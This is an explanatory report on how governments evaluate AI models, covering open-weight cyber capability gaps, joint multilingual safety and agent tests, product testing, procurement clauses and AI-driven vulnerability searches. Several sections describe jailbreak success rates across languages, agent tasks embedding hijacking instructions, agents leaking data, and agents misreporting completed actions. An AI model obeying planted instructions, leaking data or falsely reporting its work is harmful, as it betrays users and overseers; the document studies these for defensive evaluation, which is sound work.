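UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the gap has narrowed to 4 to 7 months, based on results from both short tasks and long simulated attacks.

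The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those needing an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on a different set of cyber benchmarks, which makes the four-month figure more convincing.

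The gap was wider on long attacks. GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the leading models even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4 Pro's lag on this test. UK AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

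A model's low price partly makes up for lower ability. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, though this helps only if V4 Pro has some chance of succeeding.

The gap could also widen again. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If Chinese models have been catching up this way, better detection by American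 companies would slow them down. Any estimate of the gap also goes out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after the model that UK AISI had measured.

### Who tests American models

The UK is the clearest example of a foreign government that evaluates American models. UK AISI can compare American and Chinese models with no leading national developer to defend, but it relies on the American companies for early access.

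China's best-known official tests come from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests ChinAI describes cover Chinese models, so they resemble CAISI's work with American developers more than its DeepSeek report. A Chinese office could produce a counterpart to that report without anyone's permission, at least for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, by downloading the model and following the same steps.

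## Testing jointly with other governments

Governments test models together to pool their languages and expertise, and to find out whether they would get the same results separately. The Network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The exercises are more useful for their lessons about translation, grading and settings, any of which can distort a score without anyone noticing.

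### How a joint exercise works

The members first agree on a question, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Korean as in English. They divide the work by language or subject and translate a shared set of tasks. A lead institute usually runs the main test and sends the model's answers to the other members with a marking guide, so that native speakers can grade them. Some members also run the test on their own computers to see whether the result depends on who runs it.

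When two results differ, the institutes have to find out why. Suppose institute A accepts 80 of the 100 answers it collects from a model, while institute B runs the same test and accepts 70 of its own 100. B can then grade A's answers. If B also accepts 80 of them, the graders agree and the answers differ, so the institutes should compare their settings, translations and copies of the model. If B accepts only 70 of A's answers, the graders are applying different standards and the marking guide needs revising.

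| | November 2024 | February 2025, languages | July 2025, leaks and fraud | July 2025, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan | Singapore | UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119 |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not compared |

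In the first exercise, a pilot, the US institute ran one of its benchmarks, a test of general knowledge, in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The pilot's report names only the three leads, so it is unclear what the other members did. The Network learned from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", as quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

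### Safety in ten languages

All the members had some role in the second exercise. Its language part covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, while the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with 251 jailbreaks, or attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Singapore's institute ran the tests on its Moonshot toolkit. Another model graded the answers, and then people graded them.

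People found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74% of the other's. The acceptance rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the rate in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japan's tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. Korea's institute found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If the safeguards had been equally strong in both languages, the split would have been roughly even.

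The averages can overstate a model's safety. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and some Telugu answers were nonsense. Graders often marked these as harmless because they were unrelated to the question. A model with poor Telugu can therefore get a good safety score, but a later version may be good enough at the language to answer a harmful request.

Differences in translation and law also changed what the test measured. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt treated the use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. In both cases, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a difference between the prompts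 or the laws for a difference in the model's safeguards. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though the more the prompts differ, the harder it is to compare the scores.

### When the grader and the reviewers disagreed

The automated grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. Japan's institute published its results in enough detail to show what went wrong. The table covers 400 Japanese answers from each model.

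| | Unacceptable, by reviewers | Unacceptable, by grader | Missed by grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The grader never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and almost two-thirds of Model 2's. It therefore rated 90% of Model 1's answers acceptable, compared with the reviewers' 80%, and 97% of Model 2's, compared with their 92.5%. These errors shrink the gap between the models from about 13 points to 7.5.

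Across languages, the grader and the reviewer most often disagreed because a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this because of the warning, but the reviewer rejected it because the details would still help someone test the man's DNA.

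In such cases, the members used the human decision in the published scores. They also discussed borderline answers and added a "not applicable" label for those that fitted neither category. These steps corrected the scores without making the grader more accurate. Japan's institute thought the grader was promising as a screening tool. That was slightly optimistic, because people could trust its rejections but would still have to read the answers it accepted, which made up 90% of Model 1's answers.

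The human reviewers weren't fully reliable either. Korea's four reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Only one person graded the Telugu answers. Reviewers could see the grader's decision, which may have influenced theirs, so reviewers and the grader could actually disagree more often than the published figures suggest.

In the third exercise, the Network used two automated graders and kept their decisions off the reviewers' main marking sheet. Reviewers also recorded whether each answer was comprehensible and in the right language, which makes it easier to tell a safe answer from a useless one.

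### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the US. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task used in the part on leaks and fraud. In the first, the user asked for something harmful. In the second, the request was innocent, but the material the agent had to work with contained an attempt to hijack it. The third had no attacker, but the task contained a trap, such as a password in one of the posts the agent was asked to publish.

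The agents' tools were simulations, so no real money or data moved. The members had to translate the tools as well as the tasks, which was harder than translating questions for a chatbot. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent couldn't find the customer. Some tools also behaved unrealistically. For example, a simulated search of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, rejected a common search format that the agents kept using. The testers repaired some, but not all, of the tools after trial runs.

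One model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the other passed 23%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues took this as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe. That may be right, but the scoring also lowered the pass rates. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they couldn't operate their tools. These counted as failures even though an agent that breaks down before it sends an email hasn't leaked anything. Some hijacking attempts raised the pass rates instead, because the agent copied the hidden instruction as ordinary text and so passed without having recognised an attack.

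Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or every kind of task. Each model attempted each of the 156 tasks only once per language. With that many tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 54%, so a gap of a few points between two languages could easily be due to chance.

Automated grading was less reliable for agents than for chatbots. The two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some disagreements resembled those between human trainees. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, reviewers failed it for starting, but a grader sometimes passed it for not finishing. The graders also misread some tasks. They treated one user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

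France's institute found a simple way to prevent that last mistake. The graders had to decide whether each task was malicious before they judged the agent, even though the testers, who had chosen the tasks, already knew the answer. The institute wrote a new grading prompt without this question and tried it on the full benchmark, using a model it hosted itself. The change is sensible but not yet proven, and the institute presented it as a proof of concept.

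### Which settings mattered in the cyber tests

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on 119 hacking challenges from two public benchmarks. They began with the same settings and ten attempts at each challenge, then each changed one setting at a time, which is a good way to find out why two offices might get different scores.

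Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but it was repeating unproductive work. More capable models can make better use of a higher limit, so UK AISI advises offices to try several limits before the main test.

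Repeated attempts mattered more, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges on the easier benchmark in some attempts and failed them in others. A score from a single attempt would have depended heavily on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but barely affected Model F. This may be because the testers had restricted Model F, but not Model E, to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which limits randomness at any temperature. A reader who saw only the temperature results might have concluded that Model F was steadier. UK AISI's summary also names the wrong model as the one that got worse. The error did little harm because nobody outside the exercise knows which models were tested, but it is a good reason to check a summary against the full report.

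The agents also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but some of the failures probably reflected the environment more than the models' ability.

### From San Diego to Seoul

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight principles two months later in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Five concern the test itself. Evaluators should have a clear objective and realistically estimate either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also check the quality of the design and results, use methods such as uncertainty estimates to make the results valid, and consider different languages and cultures.

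The other three principles concern reports. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. These principles are uncontroversial, which probably helped ten governments agree on them, but following them is more difficult. For example, the report on the third exercise doesn't name the models tested, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

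The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are short
- how much they should publish
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as models

When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their guidance on automated benchmarks, and three institutes each published an answer to one open question. France's institute advised setting priorities by starting from the decision the test will inform. Canada's argued for being as transparent as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreak details. Singapore's recommended testing a whole system in a realistic environment and judging how it reached a result as well as the result itself, according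 to AISI.

These answers are useful, but each is one institute's view, and none covers risk models or report templates. The guidance also leaves out agents, but members said in Seoul that their next work on best practice would focus particularly on them.

### Working in pairs

Two governments can test a model together faster than ten can. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The Network's exercises used models that had been available for months, so their results came too late to warn anyone about a new model.

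Two governments testing together also have fewer people to persuade than a larger network does. In July 2025 the Network discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada, but some members opposed it, according to the head of South Korea's institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). The members agreed to keep working together despite their different national approaches, and settled on the new name five months later.

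The Network's third exercise found that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody attacked them. To follow this up, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes built a joint test of 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, which they describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It makes sense for a large group to find a problem and two members to study it in detail.

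However, a partnership between two governments depends on their relations, and the dispute over UK AISI's access to American models became public only two months after the Kimi K3 assessment. The UK's agreement with Australia might help spread this risk, and any staff exchanges under it could teach evaluators more than grading answers remotely. The Network's clearest advantage is that it can cover nine or ten languages, which two governments can't do alone.

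### What Kenya contributes and gains

Kenya is the Network's only African member. In the second exercise, its institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. It found one answer that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't" but that the automated grader had not counted as a refusal. The other members would probably have missed this error. In the third exercise, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the cyber tests.

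In return, Kenyan staff practiced writing and grading tests and were credited as co-authors of both reports. As far as the records show, they did not run a model. Adan and colleagues traced each member's role in the exercises, and the table shows who ran tests in the second and third exercises.

| Member | Ran models, February 2025 | Ran models, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK, Australia | Yes | Yes |
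| Japan | Yes | Not recorded |
| France, South Korea, EU | Not recorded | Yes |
| Canada, Kenya | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| US | Not recorded | Did not take part |

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and others designed the graders and marking scheme used for Kenya's answers. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part in evaluation but cannot repeat the work or decide what to test. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

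Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and there is no record of it running a model either. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to concentrate on languages, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents don't show whether they did. But Canada could presumably pay for its own tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having its own computing resources.

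The missing resources need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, completed a study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. Testing a large agent would cost more, but a small budget would cover running a mid-sized open-weight model on a few hundred prompts. A modest computing grant and access to an engineer from Singapore or London who could answer questions would probably do more for Kenya's independence than another round of grading.

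Countries outside the Network have even less influence. The Network consists of AI safety institutes and other offices with a government mandate, so a country that has neither has no obvious body to send. Its members in July 2026 were the same ten that founded it. The third exercise tested two major Indian languages, Hindi and Telugu, without an Indian institute taking part, and both were among the languages the automated graders handled worst. Non-members can use Moonshot, Inspect and the published guidance for free, but they have no say in which languages or risks the Network tests next.

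### Whether the skills last

The best evidence that members gained lasting skill is that several did more in the second exercise. There is no record of France, South Korea or the EU's AI Office running models in February 2025, but all three ran tests in July. South Korea then built a new test with Singapore. The Network also corrected some of its mistakes between the exercises, which a group that only produced documents would have had little reason to do.

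Some of the people with this skill may work outside the institutes. Australia drew on experts from five research organisations and companies, including the national science agency's Data61, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This is a reasonable start for a small office, but the government could lose much of the expertise if the contracts end.

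Skills also fade without practice, and Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. Over the following year, the Network mainly produced principles, essays and guidance. These can help a new office avoid earlier mistakes, but reading that a grader gives too much weight to warnings doesn't replace the experience of finding that error in one's own results.

The Network could measure what its members have learned by giving each one the same open-weight model and 100 new tasks in a language its staff speak, and asking it to run and grade the test without help. A second institute would then repeat each test from the written record. If Kenya and Canada could both do this, they would have learned more from the exercises than the published reports can show.

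## Testing the systems that government offices use

A government office usually uses a model as part of a product, in which the model works with the office's documents, tools and staff. These can make the product work badly even when the model is good, so the office has to test the whole product. Since October 2026, a contract clause has given American agencies the right to test many of the AI products they buy. Governments have also started using AI to search their own software for flaws, and it finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

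### Why a good model score is not enough

Suppose a city housing office buys an assistant that answers tenants' questions and books repairs. The model inside it scores 95% on a benchmark that tests only reasoning. The assistant also has to find the right page of the office's rules before reasoning about it, and enter the booking afterwards. If each of these three steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about one tenant in seven gets a wrong result.

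If the office's folder still contains last year's rent policy, even an excellent model will quote the wrong rent. An assistant allowed to open every tenant's file can send one to a stranger, perhaps because it followed instructions planted in a letter from outside. If it is told to close enquiries quickly, it could close a report of a gas leak. Staff matter too, because a clerk who has to approve 200 bookings a day will probably stop reading them.

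Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes how the same weakness can cause different failures in different products. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent might pay the wrong refund.

Organisations that test real products seem to have reached a similar view. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore-led pilot that paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants most often wrote test data for the particular use and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content.

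### The steps in Singapore's guidance

The institute suggests that evaluators start with the risks by listing what the system can do, how each function could fail, which safeguards exist, and what would happen if those safeguards failed. Its steps adapt the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, which sets out tests for five risks to run before an application goes live. In the housing office, sending a tenant's file to the wrong person is worse than booking the wrong plumber, so it deserves more of the tests.

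The evaluator next needs a realistic test environment. The evaluator should reach the assistant the way tenants do, with the same filters, memory and tools, but in an isolated copy, so that a test booking doesn't send out a real plumber. Isolation can make the test slightly less realistic. For example, a copy of the tenant database with invented names protects privacy, but it may lack cases that would have confused the assistant, such as two tenants called J. Smith in the same building. The evaluator should put such cases back in and make a tool fail now and then, since real booking systems do.

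The test data should represent the system's purpose, cover all the relevant topics and failures, and resemble the way people really write. The institute recommends mapping the categories before choosing cases from each, starting with a small sample. The housing office's test data should include a message from a tenant who reports a leak, asks about rent and complains about a noisy neighbour in one long sentence.

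The evaluator then measures both the outcome and the process. An assistant that books the right plumber but opens forty other tenants' files would pass a test that measures only the outcome. Singapore AISI also advises comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done, because a tenant who is wrongly told that a repair is booked will stop calling. For a fixed procedure, the evaluator can check that the agent took the right steps in the right order. If the agent chooses its own route, the evaluator needs to check something else, for example whether the booking system ended up in the correct state.

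The institute recommends grading with a mixture of fixed rules, models and specialists. Fixed rules can check the date of a booking or look for another tenant's name in a reply. A model can judge whether an explanation is clear, though its judgements may vary between runs and it may share the biases of the system it is grading. Specialists check the results that require knowledge of the field. In the Network's exercises, an automated grader missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

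These tests have no universal pass mark. Singapore AISI proposes naming some failures that an office won't accept, however rare, and judging the rest by comparison, for example with an earlier version or with human staff. If clerks get 6% of bookings wrong, an assistant that gets 4% wrong may be good enough. The rule against unacceptable failures is sensible, but it is easy to trust a clean test result too much. If the assistant leaks no files in 100 tests, the exact 95% interval for its true leak rate still extends to 3.6%. At that rate, it would leak files more than 700 times in 20,000 enquiries. The office would do better to stop the assistant from opening files it doesn't need.

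Testing continues after launch because the model, the documents and the users all change. The office can keep its test cases and rerun them after each update. A neighbouring city could use the same method but could not rely on the office's score, since the institute acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare.

### The agreement between GSA and CAISI

Most agencies don't have the staff to do all this alone. On 18 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, announced that CAISI would help. The work centres on USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in 2025, where agencies can try and compare AI tools.

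CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests "within real federal workflows", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The two also plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, adds that CAISI will support guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. A workflow test might compare the errors made and the time taken when caseworkers summarise the same fifty files with two models. If the platform doesn't hold an agency's records and permissions, the agency will still have to repeat the test in its own system.

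The agreement's results are less clear than its promises. In March, GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current evaluation practices, its scoring rubric or whether it would publish the assessments. NIST and GSA have each since produced something an agency could use, although it is unclear whether either came out of the agreement. In August NIST released a draft of its "TEVV-Athlon" framework, a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). GSA wrote a right to test into its contracts.

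### The right to test purchased AI

A buyer can test a product only as far as the contract and the supplier's software allow. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, would have let the government assess a purchased system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time and with its own benchmarks. The contractor would have had to supply tools for running those benchmarks automatically, but the government would not have had to disclose its tests.

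Keeping the tests secret stops a contractor from tuning its product to pass them, but it also stops a contractor who fails from finding out whether the test was faulty. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revised June draft partly addressed this objection. The draft would require the government to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against the contractor.

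Much of the industry's criticism concerned other parts of the March draft, which banned foreign AI components, gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose, and barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies. In June, GSA softened the ban and dropped the other two provisions. In August, the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the changes but still called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, and asked for a phased introduction.

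GSA issued the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October for new solicitations. It is a "class deviation", which FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or makes a formal rule. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

The issued clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments and lets it suspend use of a system at any time. The right is to assess "the LLM" (large language model), but the clause's title uses that abbreviation for whole AI systems, so the right probably still covers the product and not just the model.

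The government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose answers they dislike. Graders also couldn't mark consistently without a definition of "ideological".

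Other parts of the clause should make testing easier. A contractor must report any change that materially weakens a system's safeguards or performance within seven days, so the agency knows when to repeat its tests. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works in several steps must also make available a summary of its recorded steps. An evaluator could use this summary to see which files an assistant opened, but not the model's internal reasoning.

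The clause does not cover every language model a contractor uses. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. If a consultant uses a chatbot in its own back office to help write a report, the agency has no right under this clause to test the chatbot. The right to test is also of little use to an agency that has no test to run, so the promised checklists matter more now than they did in March.

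### NIST's private test data

An agency choosing between models may also be able to use NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a programme of private tests that opened in July 2026. Keeping the test data in a closed environment prevents contamination and lets the owners of sensitive datasets take part without making their data public (NIST, 2026).

An organisation that submits a dataset and a task learns how leading models perform on the task. A geological survey could find out which model reads its rock images best without releasing the images. NIST intends to add enough security to handle controlled but unclassified government information, and to publish a leaderboard with named models and measures of uncertainty.

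The programme is still tiny. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests. The programme measures models on datasets, so the survey would still have to test the finished product with its own permissions and staff.

### Searching government software with AI

Government offices can also use the kind of model they test to look for flaws in their ordinary software. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a month-long British pilot in which teams from nine government organisations searched code that departments had already published. The centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the technology department, worked with UK AISI. Starting with public code was convenient because the departments had checked it before publication and could share it with AI companies with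 little further review.

One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models investigate what the tools flagged. The centre concluded that how teams organised the search mattered more than which leading model they used. This is encouraging for an office that can't get the newest model, although the teams built their own tools and the pilot was not a controlled comparison.

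The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, and some were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways.

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, said that two pilots had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, NDTV Profit reported. By December the total had reached 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, according to parliamentary documents cited in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026). If that total includes the 407 from June, the second pilot contributed about 945.

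#### What "potential" means and what has been repaired

Someone still has to check each potential vulnerability. The model may have misread the code, or two teams may have reported the same flaw. A real flaw may be in a program that no outsider can reach, or another control may block its use. The government hasn't said how many of the 1,352 potential vulnerabilities turned out to be real and exploitable, so the number is a better measure of the search's output than of the danger to the public.

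Accounts of the repairs also differ. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports the October announcement that the pilots had helped to "identify and fix" over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. On 1 December, a government spokesperson made the narrower claim that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. The narrower claim is safer to rely on because it matches what the Government Cyber Coordination Centre wrote about the first pilot. The number of less serious flaws that remain is unknown.

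Narayan also said that the average time to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes him crediting the government's central monitoring service, so the drop isn't a result of the AI pilots.

### Triage

Triage means deciding which findings deserve attention and in what order. It can take far more work than the search. For example, if an AI search produces 1,000 findings and a specialist needs four hours to check each one, checking them all takes 4,000 hours, or 100 working weeks for one person. If 30% of the findings are real, that is about 13 hours for each of the 300 confirmed flaws, not counting repairs.

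The search would cost £32,000 at the British pilot's rate of £32 per finding. The checking would cost £160,000, five times as much, if an hour of the specialist's time costs £40.

An automated filter can reduce the work, but it will also discard some real flaws. For example, it might remove half of the 700 false findings but also 15 of the 300 real ones.

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
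| Findings to check | 1,000 | 635 |
| Hours of checking | 4,000 | 2,540 |
| Working weeks for one person | 100 | 63.5 |
| Real flaws confirmed | 300 | 285 |
| Hours per confirmed flaw | 13.3 | 8.9 |

The filter saves about 36 weeks but leaves 15 flaws in place. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those flaws are, so the specialist should check a random sample of the discarded findings. Checking 50 would take 200 hours and reveal about two real flaws on average. If any of them is serious, the filter is too strict.

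Checking the most serious findings first also helps. If the model rates 60 of the findings as critical, one person can check those in six weeks and leave the rest until later. But the model's ratings need checking too, because minor flaws can combine into a serious one, as they did in ChatGPT Agent.

Repairs can take even longer than triage. Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* describes figures that Anthropic reported in May 2026. Its Mythos Preview model had found more than 23,000 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers had fixed 97 of them. Anthropic had formally reported only a fraction of the findings to the maintainers, so the figures aren't a fair measure of how fast they work. They do show that a model can find possible vulnerabilities faster than people can validate, report and patch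 them.

In July 2026, the American government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Joshua Copeland, a security director quoted in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, said it would need to detect duplicates, require a minimum of evidence and have someone independent validate the findings. A single office needs to do the same on a smaller scale.

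### What an office needs before it starts a search

Before scanning anything, the office should have a list of its programs and the name of the person responsible for each one. Otherwise its specialist will spend much of those four hours looking for someone who knows what a program does. For software that the office didn't write, it also needs a contact at the supplier who can receive a private report.

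A government must decide which code it can send to an outside company. The British government plans to extend its searches to unpublished code, where that choice is harder. India's approach may suit such code better because it relies mostly on models that a government can run itself. NDTV Profit's *India Uses AI To Stress-Test Nearly 500 Government Apps For Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that India's computer emergency team built a sandbox where nine or ten open-source models and one or two Indian ones tested nearly 500 government applications and systems in about a month. The Indian official who described the tests did not say how many flaws they found, so it is hard to judge how well the models did.

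The office also needs an isolated copy of each program, because an agent that tests a suspected flaw on a live benefits system could interrupt people's payments. It should protect the list of findings as carefully as the systems themselves, since anyone who stole it would know where to attack. Someone must have the authority to take a service offline if it has a critical flaw that nobody can fix quickly.

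Finally, an office should not look for weaknesses faster than it can repair them. Two specialists who can each spare 20 hours a week can together check ten findings in that time, and at the rate in the example about three will be real. If the programmers can fix only two a week, the office should scan one service, repair the weaknesses it finds and scan the repaired code again before moving on to the next service.

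## Publishing results and staying independent

A government office that has tested an AI model must decide how much of the result to publish. If it publishes too little, nobody can check the result, but publishing working attacks would help criminals. The office also needs the freedom to publish findings that its own government or a friendly company dislikes. In 2026 the American centre, CAISI, lost some of that freedom, though it still published some results.

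### What to publish and what to withhold

Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be as open as safety allows (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry department, ISED). An evaluator should publish at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the result's uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest.

Readers need to know the purpose of a test because its score can be good evidence for one question and poor evidence for another. A test in which an ordinary user asks once reveals little about how the model would respond to a criminal who rephrases the same request hundreds of times. The published method should include the date of the questions, since a correct answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" may be wrong a year later. If another model marked the answers, the evaluator should publish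 that model's version and prompt, and say how thoroughly people checked its marking.

The institute would keep dangerous datasets, working attacks and some of the test questions private. An office that has written questions about chemical weapons can still explain how it made and checked them, perhaps with a few harmless invented examples. It can describe a jailbreak test in general terms, as long as a reader couldn't work out the technique. Ordinary questions also need some protection to prevent contamination. How much to hold back is an open question, but the institute thinks it must be a large share, since a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones.

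Developers still need the private details of an attack to fix the weakness, and ISED suggests that trusted governments could receive sensitive findings under appropriate controls. This is sensible, but it lets the office decide what counts as dangerous, so an office under pressure could hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The office should therefore say what it has withheld and why.

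### A short result statement

The following invented statement covers all of this in one paragraph:

> The office tested whether Model X can assign the right billing code to a hospital discharge letter, to help hospitals decide whether to try it. Version 3.1 tried to code each of 100 invented English letters once, at temperature 0, without tools and with its usual safeguards on. Two clinical coders had agreed on the correct codes beforehand, and a program checked the model's answers against them. The model got 83 right (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%). The letters covered general medicine only, and the office did not test for agent hijacking. The developer provided free access and saw this statement a week before publication but could not change it. The office has published 20 letters and is keeping 80 private so that developers can't train on them.

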